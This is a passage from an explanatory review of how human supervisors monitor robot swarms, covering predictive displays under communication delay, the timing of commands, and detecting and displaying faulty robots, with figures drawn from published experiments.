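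Forecasts may also be least certain around the time of decision, when the supervisor most needs them. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) analyses experiments in which 100 Kilobots, small laboratory robots, chose between two identical sites. It scores each run from 0, when neither site has more support, to 1, when all the robots back the same site, and counts a decision as made when the score reaches 0.5. The scores differed most between runs at almost exactly the typical time of decision, when some swarms had nearly agreed on a site and others were still divided. Identical sites are an extreme case, and a large difference in value should make the outcome easier to predict.

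Sometimes a swarm never agrees. *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making through heterogeneous mean-field modeling*, a 2023 simulation study of 200 agents, includes settings in which no run reached a consensus within 50,000 steps. Consensus there required all 200 agents to agree, a much stricter condition than a quorum of 30 per cent. In *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a few runs took far longer than the rest because misleading observations had skewed one robot's belief. With a quorum, a single holdout can't delay the decision, but rival groups can still keep each other below the threshold.

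A forecast would convey its uncertainty better if it showed a range of times and the chance that the swarm reaches no decision. It would also put the runner-up's bar beside the leader's and mark how far each had moved in the last minute. If support stopped growing, the time estimate should disappear, since dividing the remaining distance by a speed near zero gives a meaningless number. None of these experiments tested such a display, and the extra bars might slow down a supervisor watching four colonies.

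Slow progress can also be a sign that the swarm is making the wrong choice. When Cody and colleagues ran the corrected algorithm without a supervisor, easy decisions that took longer were more often wrong, with a correlation of −0.44 between time and success. With the original algorithm, hard decisions that took longer were more often right (0.44), probably because the colony had not rushed to a poor site nearby. A supervisor therefore needs to know which algorithm the drones are running to decide whether a slow bar is a reason to step in.

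## How can a display show what the swarm will do next when the link is slow?

On a slow link, the supervisor's picture of the swarm is already old when it appears, and commands reach the robots late. Both delays are called latency, and they add up. If a picture takes 10 seconds to arrive and the supervisor immediately sends a command that takes another 10, the command reaches the robots 20 seconds after the moment shown in the picture. The supervisor also has to wait 20 seconds after sending the command to see the robots begin to respond.

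The distance a robot covers in that gap is its speed multiplied by the sum of the two delays. The simulated drones in the roof search fly at 60 kilometres an hour, so with a delay of one second each way, each drone is 33 metres from where the picture showed it.

Barca (2026) writes in *A review of human swarm interaction* that latency is still a significant problem for remote swarms, notes that opponents often jam military radio, and calls for more research on poor communication links. Under water, robots usually have to communicate by sound, which takes about 10 seconds to travel 15 kilometres. Walker describes an ocean swarm that could exchange data with its operators only when the robots surfaced. A display for that swarm would have to forecast its behaviour up to the next surfacing. Radio signals take between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. With a delay of 10 minutes each way, robots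 moving at half a metre a second could travel 600 metres during the round trip.

Much shorter delays matter when a person steers continuously. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 10 people who controlled one robot with delays of up to 500 milliseconds. Brain activity first changed significantly at delays of 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the changes levelled off above 400. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), people moved a swarm with one hand, and delay was their most common complaint about the physical robots. Users of the same controller in virtual reality did not complain about delay. A supervisor who sends only occasional commands can work with longer delays, but has to predict further ahead.

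### Commands that arrive before the swarm has settled

The neglect time in the fan-out formula measures a robot's neglect tolerance, which implies that the supervisor should return before that time runs out. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the idea of neglect benevolence for cases in which waiting helps the swarm. Both ideas can apply to the same swarm, which may benefit from a minute of neglect but suffer if neglected for an hour.

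In one simulation, a command gave all the robots the same heading, but each robot received it with a random error, often of more than 60 degrees. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its heading with those of the neighbours it could sense within 4 metres. This averaging gradually aligned the robots, but another command would introduce new errors.

Suppose robots A, B and C are side by side, 2 metres apart, with B in the middle. They move at half a metre a second. After a command, B goes straight ahead while A turns 60 degrees to the left and C turns 60 degrees to the right. The table shows how far B then is from each neighbour:

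| Time since the first command | One command, then left alone | A new command every two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2.0 metres | 2.0 metres |
| 2 seconds | 2.9 metres | 2.9 metres |
| 4 seconds | 3.4 metres | 3.9 metres |
| 6 seconds | 3.7 metres | 4.8 metres, out of range |
| 10 seconds | 3.9 metres | Out of range |

If the supervisor waits, the robots agree on a heading just before they lose contact. If the supervisor keeps sending commands, B loses both neighbours within six seconds. The last column assumes that each command scatters the robots in the same way. Random errors would often partly cancel out, so most swarms would take longer to break up.

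### An experiment with ten seconds of delay each way

Walker and colleagues tested how delay affected 21 people as they guided 40 simulated robots in a search for 40 hidden targets in a square area 100 metres across. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could pass over a target without finding it. People could stop the robots, give them a heading, or turn on rules that pushed close neighbours apart and pulled distant ones together.

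Everyone worked under three conditions, in random order and on different maps: no delay, a delay of 10 seconds each way, and the same delay with a predictive display. This display drew a faint copy of each robot where it would be up to 20 seconds after the picture, assuming it kept going straight. If a command was already on its way, the forecast stopped when the command would arrive, so it didn't show how the swarm would respond. For example, three seconds after someone sent a command, the forecast reached only 17 seconds past the picture.

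| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Coverage of target-rich areas, square metres per second | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay significantly reduced the number of targets found (p = .021) and coverage (p = .007). With the predictive display, neither measure differed significantly from the no-delay condition (p = .467 and p = .196). Walker and colleagues concluded that prediction removed the harm from delay. In a second paper on the work, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012), they wrote more cautiously that prediction "helped to remove these effects".

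On average, people with the predictive display recovered about two-thirds of the targets and half of the coverage lost to delay, which is encouraging. But with only 21 people, finding no difference between delay with prediction and no delay does not show that prediction removed the effect of delay. If the p values come from ordinary paired t-tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that effect runs from about 3.8 fewer targets to 1.8 more than with no delay. This range includes both a full recovery and a loss of about three targets, which is how many people lost without prediction.

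A better test of the display would compare delay with and without prediction, but Walker and colleagues do not report that comparison. Under the same assumptions, its p value for targets would be around 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment therefore suggests that prediction helps, but does not establish it. No replication seems to have been published.

The other two rows of the table concern neglect benevolence. Connectivity here is calculated from the links between robots. It is zero if the swarm has split, and higher when the swarm is harder to split. People sent fewer commands when there was a delay, and their swarms were significantly better connected. Walker and colleagues attribute this to people waiting to see the result of one command before sending the next, which gave the robots time to agree on a heading.

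However, people without a delay found the most targets, even though they sent the most commands and had the least connected swarms. In his dissertation, Walker says the experiment showed that people who sent frequent commands performed worse, but the averages for the three conditions suggest the opposite. Delay itself also makes steering harder, so comparing these conditions can't isolate the benefit of waiting.

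Some people often turned on the rules that controlled spacing, which kept the swarm together but made its heading less accurate. Others rarely used these rules, so their robots agreed on a heading more often but covered less ground. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

### Where a straight-line forecast goes wrong

The predictive display calculated each robot's position from this formula, where t is the number of seconds after the picture and θ is the robot's heading:

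forecast position = position in the picture + 0.5 × t × (cos θ, sin θ)

At half a metre a second, a robot travels 10 metres in 20 seconds. If it turns just after the picture and then goes straight, the forecast will be wrong by 2 × 10 × sin(turn ÷ 2) metres. A 30-degree turn gives an error of 5.2 metres. The robots could sense a target only within 4 metres, and any turn of more than about 23 degrees makes the error larger than that, so a robot that the display shows directly over a target might fail to detect it. If the robot turns halfway through the 20 seconds, the error is half as large.

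A summary of the forecast, such as the swarm's average position, would hide an error caused by one robot turning but not one caused by the whole swarm turning. If one of 40 robots turns by 30 degrees, the average position moves only 13 centimetres from the forecast, but if all 40 turn together, it moves 5.2 metres.

The forecast is least accurate just after a command takes effect, when the robots have scattered and are about to turn back toward a common heading. In the earlier example with A, B and C, a display that projected their first headings would show A and C 21 metres apart after 20 seconds. If the robots follow their averaging rule, A and C will be about 8 metres apart and still in contact through B. A supervisor who saw the forecast might send a correction to keep the swarm together and instead scatter robots that were about to settle.

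### Running the rules forward

A computer can avoid this mistake by simulating the robots' rules instead of extending their present paths. For A, B and C, it would calculate each round of averaging and show them coming into agreement. It could also include commands still on their way to the robots, which the 2012 display left out.

A single simulation may be misleading if the supervisor's data are incomplete. The computer can instead run many simulations, each with different plausible values for the missing data, and draw where the robots end up. For example, when A, B and C started with headings of 0, 30 and 120 degrees, they could settle anywhere between about 43 and 60 degrees, depending on which robots could hear each other. After ten metres of travel on those headings, the possible positions would be up to 3 metres apart, which a display could show as a small shaded area.

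If C might have lost contact, some runs would show A and B travelling at 15 degrees and C at 120. After each had travelled 10 metres, C would be about 16 metres from the other two. One large shaded area would imply that robots could be anywhere in between, so the display would be clearer if it drew the two outcomes separately and gave the chance of each. If 20 out of 100 runs ended in a split, the estimated chance of a split would be 20 per cent, give or take about 8 percentage points. More runs would narrow that margin but would not correct a simulation that used the wrong rules or left out the wind.

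In *Every Move You Make*, Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026) studied displays that predict a robot's near-future motion under delay. They concluded that the predictions were effective only when the display showed how uncertain the path was, which let operators plan ahead instead of reacting. The study covered remote control of robots in general, so designers still need to test the result with swarms, where many uncertain paths could clutter the screen.

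Abioye, Hunt and colleagues tested repeated simulation with 180 people in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (2025). Participants had six minutes and a budget of £2,000 to complete 40 drone deliveries. They could use 3 to 10 drones, and each extra drone made the work faster but more expensive. A central program assigned the deliveries, so the drones were closer to a planned fleet than a swarm.

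The computer simulated the rest of the mission many times, and the display showed the time by which the mission had a 99 per cent chance of being complete. The buttons for adding and removing a drone also showed how each action would change the completion time and cost. For comparison, some people saw a random time between 200 and 400 seconds in the future instead of a real forecast.

In the first two experiments, each with 60 people, everyone worked once with a forecast and once without:

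| | Real forecast: without, then with it | Dummy forecast: without, then with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within six minutes | 29, then 46 | 25, then 46 |
| Also finished within 10 per cent of the budget | 19, then 35 | 19, then 25 |

The columns compare the two conditions and do not show the order in which people tried them. The dummy raised the number of people who finished on time at least as much as the real forecast did. One likely reason is that it never predicted a finish less than 200 seconds away, so late in every mission it warned of failure and encouraged people to add drones. The real forecast's advantage was that it helped more people finish on time while staying close to the budget. Comparing the real forecast only with a blank screen would have overstated how much its accuracy helped.

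Simulation also requires the designer to know the robots' rules. Where the rules are unknown or too slow to simulate, a computer may be able to learn the group's motion from data. *A Call to Lagrangian Action* (2026) describes a model trained on 50 snapshots of 1,000 simulated birds that followed Reynolds's rules. The model forecast another 50 snapshots, reproducing the flock's inward and outward movements but missing some finer details. A forecast like this might suit an outline or heat map better than a display of individual robots.

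### Keeping a digital twin of the swarm

A digital twin is a simulation that a computer keeps in step with a real system by feeding it data from that system. With a delay of 10 seconds each way, a twin of a swarm could produce a forecast as follows:

1. A report arrives showing the swarm as it was 10 seconds ago. The computer corrects the twin's record of that moment.
2. It simulates the next 10 seconds, including any commands that reached the robots during that time. This gives an estimate of the swarm now.
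3. It simulates another 10 seconds, including the commands still on their way. This gives the state that a new command would meet.
4. It adds the command the supervisor is considering and simulates the result.

Engineers have long used a similar method for single robots. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes the Smith predictor, which uses a local model of the remote robot and its surroundings to estimate the feedback that would arrive without the delay. A twin of a swarm also has to model the links between the robots, because those links affect how a command spreads.

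*Thermodynamic Digital Twins* (2026) tested a digital twin that extrapolates a swarm's motion as a group, which reduces the need to send every robot's state repeatedly. In a simulation with a round-trip delay of 400 milliseconds, an automatic controller that used the twin's predictions overshot its target less and settled faster than one that reacted to the delayed data. The delay never varied and no person was involved, so the test provides little evidence about how well a supervisor would do with the same forecast on an unreliable link.

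*Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins* linked a group of small, real wheeled robots to a digital twin, a simulation of them. The user gestured to direct a virtual agent in the simulation, and the agent herded the swarm like a sheepdog.

No twin can predict an event that its data and rules gave no sign of. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) describes a related limit in remote driving, where projected paths give the driver useful cues but do not recover what the delayed video is missing. In the flood search, a forecast based on a picture from 10 seconds ago would not show a power line that fell five seconds ago. The display should therefore give the age of the last report and distinguish reported positions from estimated ones, perhaps by drawing the reported positions as solid shapes and the estimated ones as faint shapes.

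### When only a few robots can report

A display can also be out of date because only a few robots can report at a time. In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations* (2012), Nunnally, Walker and colleagues tested this with 25 people and 30 simulated robots. People searched for six coloured targets and had to say which region of the map each one was in. This appears to be the experiment from Walker's dissertation in which people did as well with a summary as with every robot on the screen, and worse on a slow link, although the dissertation lists 40 robots rather than 30.

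On the slowest link, one robot reported at a time and the screen showed the last 21 reports, so at least nine robots were always missing and the reports were of different ages. On the medium link, the screen showed a summary of the swarm, and on the fastest it showed every robot.

People sent fewer commands on the slowest link than on the other two, probably because they had to wait for enough reports to judge what the swarm was doing. Swarms on the slowest link were also significantly less connected, and across all the trials, people who sent more commands had better-connected swarms. This differs from the 2012 delay experiment, where sending fewer commands was associated with better connectivity.

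The type of command explains much of the difference. Walker and colleagues' participants gave the swarm a heading, whereas Nunnally and colleagues' participants gave it a point to move toward. Two robots 4 metres apart travel almost in parallel toward a point 100 metres ahead, because their headings differ by only 2 degrees. If the point is 4 metres ahead, the difference is 53 degrees and the robots converge. Some participants found that frequently choosing points close to the swarm kept it together, although their instructions had warned that sending commands too soon could break it up.

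Neglect benevolence therefore depends on the command as well as on the time since the last one. A display with only a prompt to wait would have discouraged a strategy that worked.

### The best moment for a command

Waiting can help even if the robots make no errors and the swarm is in no danger of splitting. Suppose some drones are 100 metres apart and have orders to gather at one point. Their rule halves the distance between them every minute. The supervisor then decides that they should stay 40 metres apart, and under this new command the drones will halve the remaining difference from 40 metres every minute. The table shows how long they take to get within a metre of the new spacing:

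| When the new command arrives | Spacing at that moment | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 metres | 5.9 minutes |
| After 1 minute | 50 metres | 4.3 minutes |
| After 1 minute 19 seconds | 40 metres | 1.3 minutes |
| After 2 minutes | 25 metres | 5.9 minutes |
| After 3 minutes | 12.5 metres | 7.8 minutes |

The old command takes the drones quickly through the 40-metre spacing that the supervisor wants, whereas the new command would slow them down as they approached it. The best time for the new command is therefore when the drones reach that spacing. This example is simplified, and a real swarm has many distances and headings that may not reach the right values together.

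Latency makes it harder to judge when to send the command. With a delay of 10 seconds each way, the supervisor has to send it while the display still shows a spacing of about 50 metres. If they wait until the display shows 40 metres, the drones will be 32 metres apart when the command arrives, and the total time will be 4.7 minutes instead of 1.3.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the effect and proves that it exists for a class of linear systems that includes simple averaging rules like these. It also gives an algorithm that calculates the best time for a command, and suggests that automated aids could use the algorithm to help people.

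People can learn some of this timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (2015), Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues asked people to redirect a swarm from one formation to another and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. People learned to come close to it, and displays that showed the values the robots were trying to agree on could improve their performance. But Li, Nam and colleagues report in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that people in that research almost always acted too early. This fits Alzihabi and colleagues' finding that people underestimate time when predicting a hidden group's arrival.

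Li and colleagues tested an aid for guiding ten simulated robots past obstacles by planning a series of behaviours, such as flocking north and then gathering. People entered how long each behaviour should last, and the aid calculated the best behaviours for those times. Eleven people had access to the aid and ten did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in path length or time taken, and people with the aid used it for only about a quarter of their plans. The aid could take up to eight seconds to respond, and it sometimes led the robots to a point where an obstacle blocked the way to the goal.

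The aid also left the timing to people, who were known to get it wrong. According to a summary published by Carnegie Mellon University, Nagavalli's doctoral thesis includes an algorithm that chooses both the behaviours and their durations, but only for behaviours based on robots reaching agreement.

A simpler aid could show how close the swarm is to settling. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating neglect benevolence from the time since the last command, how accurately the swarm is following its ordered direction, and how well it is holding together. On a slow link, the display would have to forecast the last two measures for when the next command will arrive. For the gathering drones, it could also count down to the best time to send the command, 20 seconds before the picture is due to show them 40 metres apart.

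## How can a supervisor be shown which robots are failing?

A supervisor can often ignore the loss of a few robots because the rest of the swarm carries on without them. Partly failed robots can do more harm than completely failed ones because their neighbours keep reacting to them.

### When one failure matters

Bjerknes and Winfield tested this with ten small wheeled robots in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013). The swarm had to travel to an infra-red beacon, although no single robot could sense the beacon's direction. A robot that had gone 2.5 seconds without avoiding a neighbour turned back toward the group. Robots in the beacon's light also kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow, which made the group drift toward the beacon. The method needed at least five robots.

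A robot that lost all power became an obstacle for the others to avoid, while one whose sensors failed might wander off. The worst case was a robot with dead motors and working electronics. It went on giving off the infra-red flashes that the robots used to find one another, so its neighbours kept turning back toward it and it anchored the swarm. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the swarm took to leave failed robots behind, with ten runs for each case:

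| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Even in those six runs, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the two failed ones.

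A larger swarm does not solve the problem, because it moves more slowly and has further to go before its last robot is clear. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated that each robot adds about 88 seconds to the time needed to get away, so a swarm of 40 would need 59 minutes. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, between four and five of the 40 would fail in that time. Their model assumes that the swarm can cope with at most four failures, so its estimated chance of working is only 50 per cent. If the robots lasted 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 would have a 90 per cent chance.

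These figures are rough. They extend results from ten robots to much larger swarms, treat every failure as the worst kind, and apply to one algorithm. But they show that adding robots can make a swarm less reliable.

A robot can also mislead its neighbours by sending wrong data. In the flood search, a drone with a faulty camera might score every roof as perfect and keep recruiting other drones to support a bad one. Its recruits may correct the mistake when they inspect the roof themselves, but until then they add to the support shown on the supervisor's screen.

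### Spotting failures by eye

People are poor at noticing such failures from the swarm's movement. Walker's recognition experiment left open whether people can tell how many robots have dropped out. *Detecting Swarm Degradation* (Capiola, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 2021 experiment on that question, and both times people did badly at judging whether, and to what extent, robots had stopped flocking with the others.

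Capiola and colleagues also used a computer to find clusters of robots in the simulations, and the clusters correlated with the swarm's reliability. A display could therefore use clustering as a warning, if the calculation can run fast enough during a mission. The warning would not necessarily show which robots were responsible for the problem.

In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues (2023) asked people to watch a simulated search and rescue mission, detect when the swarm's behaviour had degraded, and say whether faulty or malicious robots were the cause. Both tasks were difficult, and accuracy depended on the kind of degradation. People who interacted more with the swarm were not significantly more accurate. Bullock and colleagues expect supervisors to need specific training and a carefully designed swarm.

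In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021), people saw an on-screen announcement of the failure, so they did not have to notice it themselves. Twenty-three people watched 256 simulated robots search for targets, and between 5 and 50 per cent of the robots degraded after one minute. People could then change the swarm's heading once. They rated the swarm's trustworthiness at an average of 3.67 out of 5 when 5 per cent of the robots had degraded and 3.09 when half had. Neither this difference nor the effect on how soon people intervened was statistically significant. Hamdan and colleagues say that their sample was too small to detect modest effects.

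There are few experiments of this kind, and these three concerned the state of the whole swarm. They do not show how well a supervisor could pick out the faulty robots, with or without help from the display.

### How robots find faults

The simplest method is for each robot to check itself. It can compare what its motors and sensors are doing with a model of what they should be doing, and report any mismatch. This can detect a jammed wheel or a broken sensor, but a robot with a dead battery or a crashed computer cannot report anything.

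A robot's neighbours can notice when it goes silent. *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009) borrows a method from fireflies that flash together. Each robot flashes its lights and adjusts its timing to match its neighbours. When a robot stops flashing, the others treat it as failed. IRIDIA, the Brussels laboratory behind the work, reports that real and simulated robots detected failures correctly and in good time. However, a robot with dead motors can keep flashing, so this method may miss the kind of failure that held Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm in place.

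To catch partial failures, robots can compare one another's behaviour. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, developed a method that runs in ten-second cycles:

1. Each robot observes its neighbours and answers six yes-or-no questions about each one. Does it have a neighbour within 15 centimetres? Does it have one between 15 and 30 centimetres away? Has it moved? Does it change heading as it moves? Does it turn when others are near? Does it turn when nobody is near?
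2. The robots share their answers, and the majority answer to each question stands.
3. Each robot runs a program modelled on the immune system, which learns to tolerate common patterns of answers and treat rare ones as abnormal. It judges a neighbour abnormal if the program did so for most of the past nine seconds.
4. In the last second, the robots vote. If a robot receives more than five votes about a neighbour, it adds the result to a list that spreads through the swarm.

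Tarapore and colleagues tested whether a swarm could identify a faulty member in simulations of 20 robots, one of which had a fault. When all the robots were gathering, dispersing, flocking or heading for a landmark, the swarm identified the faulty robot an average of 89 per cent of the time if its motors had stopped or its front proximity sensors gave maximum or random readings. The average fell to 55 per cent if those sensors always read zero, and to 32 per cent if the sensors for a neighbour's distance and direction gave wrong values. In a foraging task, the swarm identified a robot with that last fault only 1 per cent of the time.

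Some faults were hard to detect because they did not affect behaviour. Robots searching for food, for example, did not use the sensors that measured their neighbours' distance and direction. Such a fault may do no harm until the supervisor gives a new command that relies on the broken part. In other cases, healthy robots moved out of the faulty robot's way, which hid the fault.

When all 20 robots were healthy, the swarm treated them as normal 97 to 99 per cent of the time. False alarms remained rare when the robots changed behaviour. *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) reported that seven real robots could also reliably detect several kinds of sensor and motor fault in one another, in three tasks.

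*Bugs with Features* (2025) describes robots that use only vision. Each robot estimates its neighbours' speed from how they move across its view, and can mark a neighbour as faulty if it moves too slowly. This needs no signal from the neighbour, so it could stop healthy robots from following one that has broken down.

*Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) addresses faults that come and go. Robots compare information that reaches them along different routes through the network. If the versions disagree by more than chance would explain, the robots route messages around the suspected fault until it clears. Oğuz and colleagues report high accuracy and few false alarms when robots were moving into formation. A supervisor's display would need to record these faults, since a robot might look healthy again by the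 time anyone checked it.

### Unusual robots that are not faulty

Tarapore and colleagues' method detects rare behaviour, which may not be caused by a fault. In two of their test runs with only healthy robots, between one and five robots took longer than the rest to find the flock because of where they had started, and the swarm flagged them. In the flood search, a lone drone 400 metres from the truck may be lost or may be the scout that has found the best roof.

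Comparison with the majority also fails when most of the swarm has the same fault. For example, rain might blur the cameras of 150 of the 200 drones, so that they no longer turn away from neighbours at the usual distance. A method that treats common behaviour as normal could then pass these 150 faulty drones and flag the 50 healthy ones that still turn away at that distance.

Chin and Pinciroli (2024) studied an extreme case in which every robot's sensors are badly damaged. Their robots jointly estimate something about their surroundings, and each robot uses a statistical test to adjust how accurate it assumes its own sensors are. Another option is to compare robots with a fixed standard, such as a landmark at a known position or a simulation of a healthy robot's behaviour. Tarapore and colleagues point out that simulation requires detailed knowledge of correct behaviour in advance, which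 is a problem if that behaviour changes during the mission.

A healthy robot can also behave badly because of a faulty neighbour. The robots that circled Bjerknes and Winfield's anchored robot would have looked faulty to an observer who noticed only their lack of progress. In *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection* (2026), Cui explains that self-checks miss these victims, while votes by neighbours wrongly label them defective. Cui's robots instead emit and absorb hormone-like stress signals. A robot whose stress comes mostly from inside is probably the source of the trouble, and one whose stress comes mostly from outside is probably a victim. A display could use this distinction to direct the supervisor to the source rather than its victims.

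### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose 2 of the 200 drones are faulty, and a detector flags 95 per cent of faulty drones but also 5 per cent of healthy ones. On average, it will flag 1.9 faulty drones (0.95 × 2) and 9.9 healthy ones (0.05 × 198). The supervisor will get about 12 alarms, of which only about 16 per cent are real.

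The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common faults are. In Tarapore and colleagues' tests, one robot in 20 was faulty. At that rate, 10 of the 200 drones would be faulty, and half of this detector's alarms would be real. A detector that does well in a test with many faults may therefore give a supervisor mostly false alarms when drones seldom fail.

Requiring more than one flag before raising an alarm can help a great deal:

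| Rule for raising an alarm | Faulty drones flagged | Healthy drones flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 1.9 | 9.9 | 16% |
| Flags in two of three checks | 2.0 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Flags in two checks out of two | 1.8 | 0.5 | 78% |
| Flags in three checks out of three | 1.7 | 0.02 | 99% |

If a robot is counted as faulty only when at least two of three checks flag it, the system catches slightly more faults than with a single check and raises far fewer false alarms, but it takes longer. If each check takes ten seconds, as in Tarapore and colleagues' method, three checks take half a minute. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in that time.

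The table assumes that errors are independent, so a false alarm about a drone in one check doesn't make another about the same drone more likely. But a healthy scout that looks unusual in one check will look just as unusual ten seconds later. If all the false alarms have lasting causes like this, requiring three flags removes none of them and reduces the number of faulty drones caught from 1.9 to 1.7. If half do, requiring two flags leaves about seven alarms, 1.8 of them real, and requiring a third hardly changes that.

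Asking more neighbours has the same weakness, because they may all see the same harmless oddity. Tarapore and colleagues' method required more than five votes, but it still flagged the robots that were late to join the flock. A different kind of check is more useful. For example, a flagged drone could test its own motors, and its distance from the flock would not affect the result. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the neighbours', the supervisor would see only 2.3 alarms, 1.8 of them real.

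### Putting the alarms on the screen

People can quickly find one red dot among many grey ones. Finding it takes longer if the other dots have several colours, as they did on Roundtree and colleagues' individual display. A designer could reserve one colour for faults, draw normal drones faintly, and give faulty drones a distinct shape for colour-blind supervisors. A faulty drone's neighbours should stay visible, though, because fading them would hide any that it was holding back.

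The symbols should also distinguish different kinds of evidence of failure. A supervisor needs to respond differently to a drone that has reported a motor fault, one that has been silent for 40 seconds, and one that its neighbours have flagged as unusual. The silent drone may just be out of radio range.

With 12 alarms on the screen, colour alone does not help the supervisor decide where to look first. A ranked list could, if it took account of the possible harm as well as the chance of a fault. One simple score multiplies that chance by the number of drones the fault would affect. Here are three invented alarms from the flood search:

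| Alarm | Chance of a real fault | Drones affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 112, the only radio link to 60 others, has a weakening signal | 40% | 60 | 24 |
| Drone 58 scores every roof as perfect and has recruited 12 others | 70% | 12 | 8.4 |
| Drone 17 has stopped at the edge of the swarm | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

A list sorted only by the chance of a fault would reverse this order. The scores are only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate them. A drone about to fall on rescuers would need to go to the top whatever its score.

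Grouping related alarms would shorten the list. If nine drones slow down in the same street within a minute, they probably share a cause, such as wind, and the screen could show one alarm for the street. But one of the nine might also have a failing motor, so the supervisor should be able to open the group and see each drone, with any that differ from the rest at the top.

An alarm is also more useful if it shows how the fault will affect the mission. "Motor fault, drone 112" leaves the supervisor to work that out. In Bjerknes and Winfield's experiment, a more helpful message would have been "One robot is holding back the swarm. Expect a delay of about nine minutes." For a drone with a faulty camera, the screen could show that 12 of the 50 drones backing a roof joined because of it, so the supervisor would know how far to trust the count. The message should also offer an action. Since supervisors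 often cannot command a single robot, it might let them order the swarm to ignore the faulty drone's signals.

Someone diagnosing a fault needs more detail about individual robots. *Diagnosing Robotic Swarms 2* (Libby, Van Stralen and Zhong, 2020), a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, used a headset to show each robot's label, direction, intended path, sonar readings, intended wheel speeds and log messages over the wearer's view of the real robots. Libby and colleagues explain that a faulty robot can disrupt the working robots around it, which makes the original cause hard to find. Comparing a robot's intended path with its actual movement could help to tell a broken robot from a blocked one, since both may be standing still. The students assessed the displays for clarity and ease of extension and designed a set-up for a user study, but reported no results from one.

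There is therefore little evidence from people using fault displays. Kaminka and Elmaliach's relation tool depends on a prescribed formation, and Hunt and colleagues say they did not intend their vanishing-drone task to model real drone failure. Nobody seems to have compared how people supervise a swarm with ranked, grouped and ungrouped alarms.

Such a comparison should include faults that the detector misses, because supervisors may assume that a drone without an alarm is healthy. The display could make this mistake less likely by marking drones that no neighbour has observed recently and listing the parts that the current task does not test. For example, before the supervisor orders the drones to flock, the screen could warn that the drones have not used their distance sensors since take-off.

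## What do supervisors want a swarm to explain, and can it?

A fault alarm points a supervisor to particular robots, but the supervisor may still not know why the whole swarm has stopped or split in two. For *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023), Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn asked specialists what a swarm should be able to explain in such cases.

### What 26 swarm experts asked

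Naiseh and colleagues recruited people through two British mailing lists, one on multi-agent systems and one on trustworthy autonomous systems. Thirty-two people opened the online questionnaire. The researchers excluded four who had worked on swarms for less than a year and two who did not finish. That left 26 people: 12 researchers, six doctoral students, two lecturers and six people in industry. Sixteen had one to five years' experience.

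The experts read about a swarm of drones looking for survivors after a hurricane. In one scenario, the swarm suddenly stopped on the way to its destination. In the other, it missed some of the casualties. The experts suggested explanations for each failure and listed the questions they would ask to find the cause. Naiseh and colleagues sorted the answers into six categories and counted how often each came up:

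| Category | Example of a question | Explanations | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | How much of the swarm holds the same view? | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | Is the route free of collisions? | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | How accurately do the robots exchange information? | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | What are the limits of the sensors? | 16 | 5 |
| Scheduling | Why does this group of robots have this task? | 14 | 8 |
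| Architecture and design | How did the designers choose the size of the swarm? | 5 | 6 |

Consensus was the most common topic in both the experts' questions and their explanations. One expert wanted to know whether the swarm had a dominant decision, how dominant it was and how opinion would change. Communication and hardware made up 35 of the 100 explanations but only 11 of the 57 questions, so a designer who worked only from the questions would neglect causes that the experts thought likely.

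Many of the questions do not need a written explanation. A bar showing support for each roof answers the question about consensus, and an outline on a map shows where the swarm is. Experts more often wanted reasons when they asked about scheduling. They asked why one group of robots had a task instead of another, or what would happen if the groups swapped.

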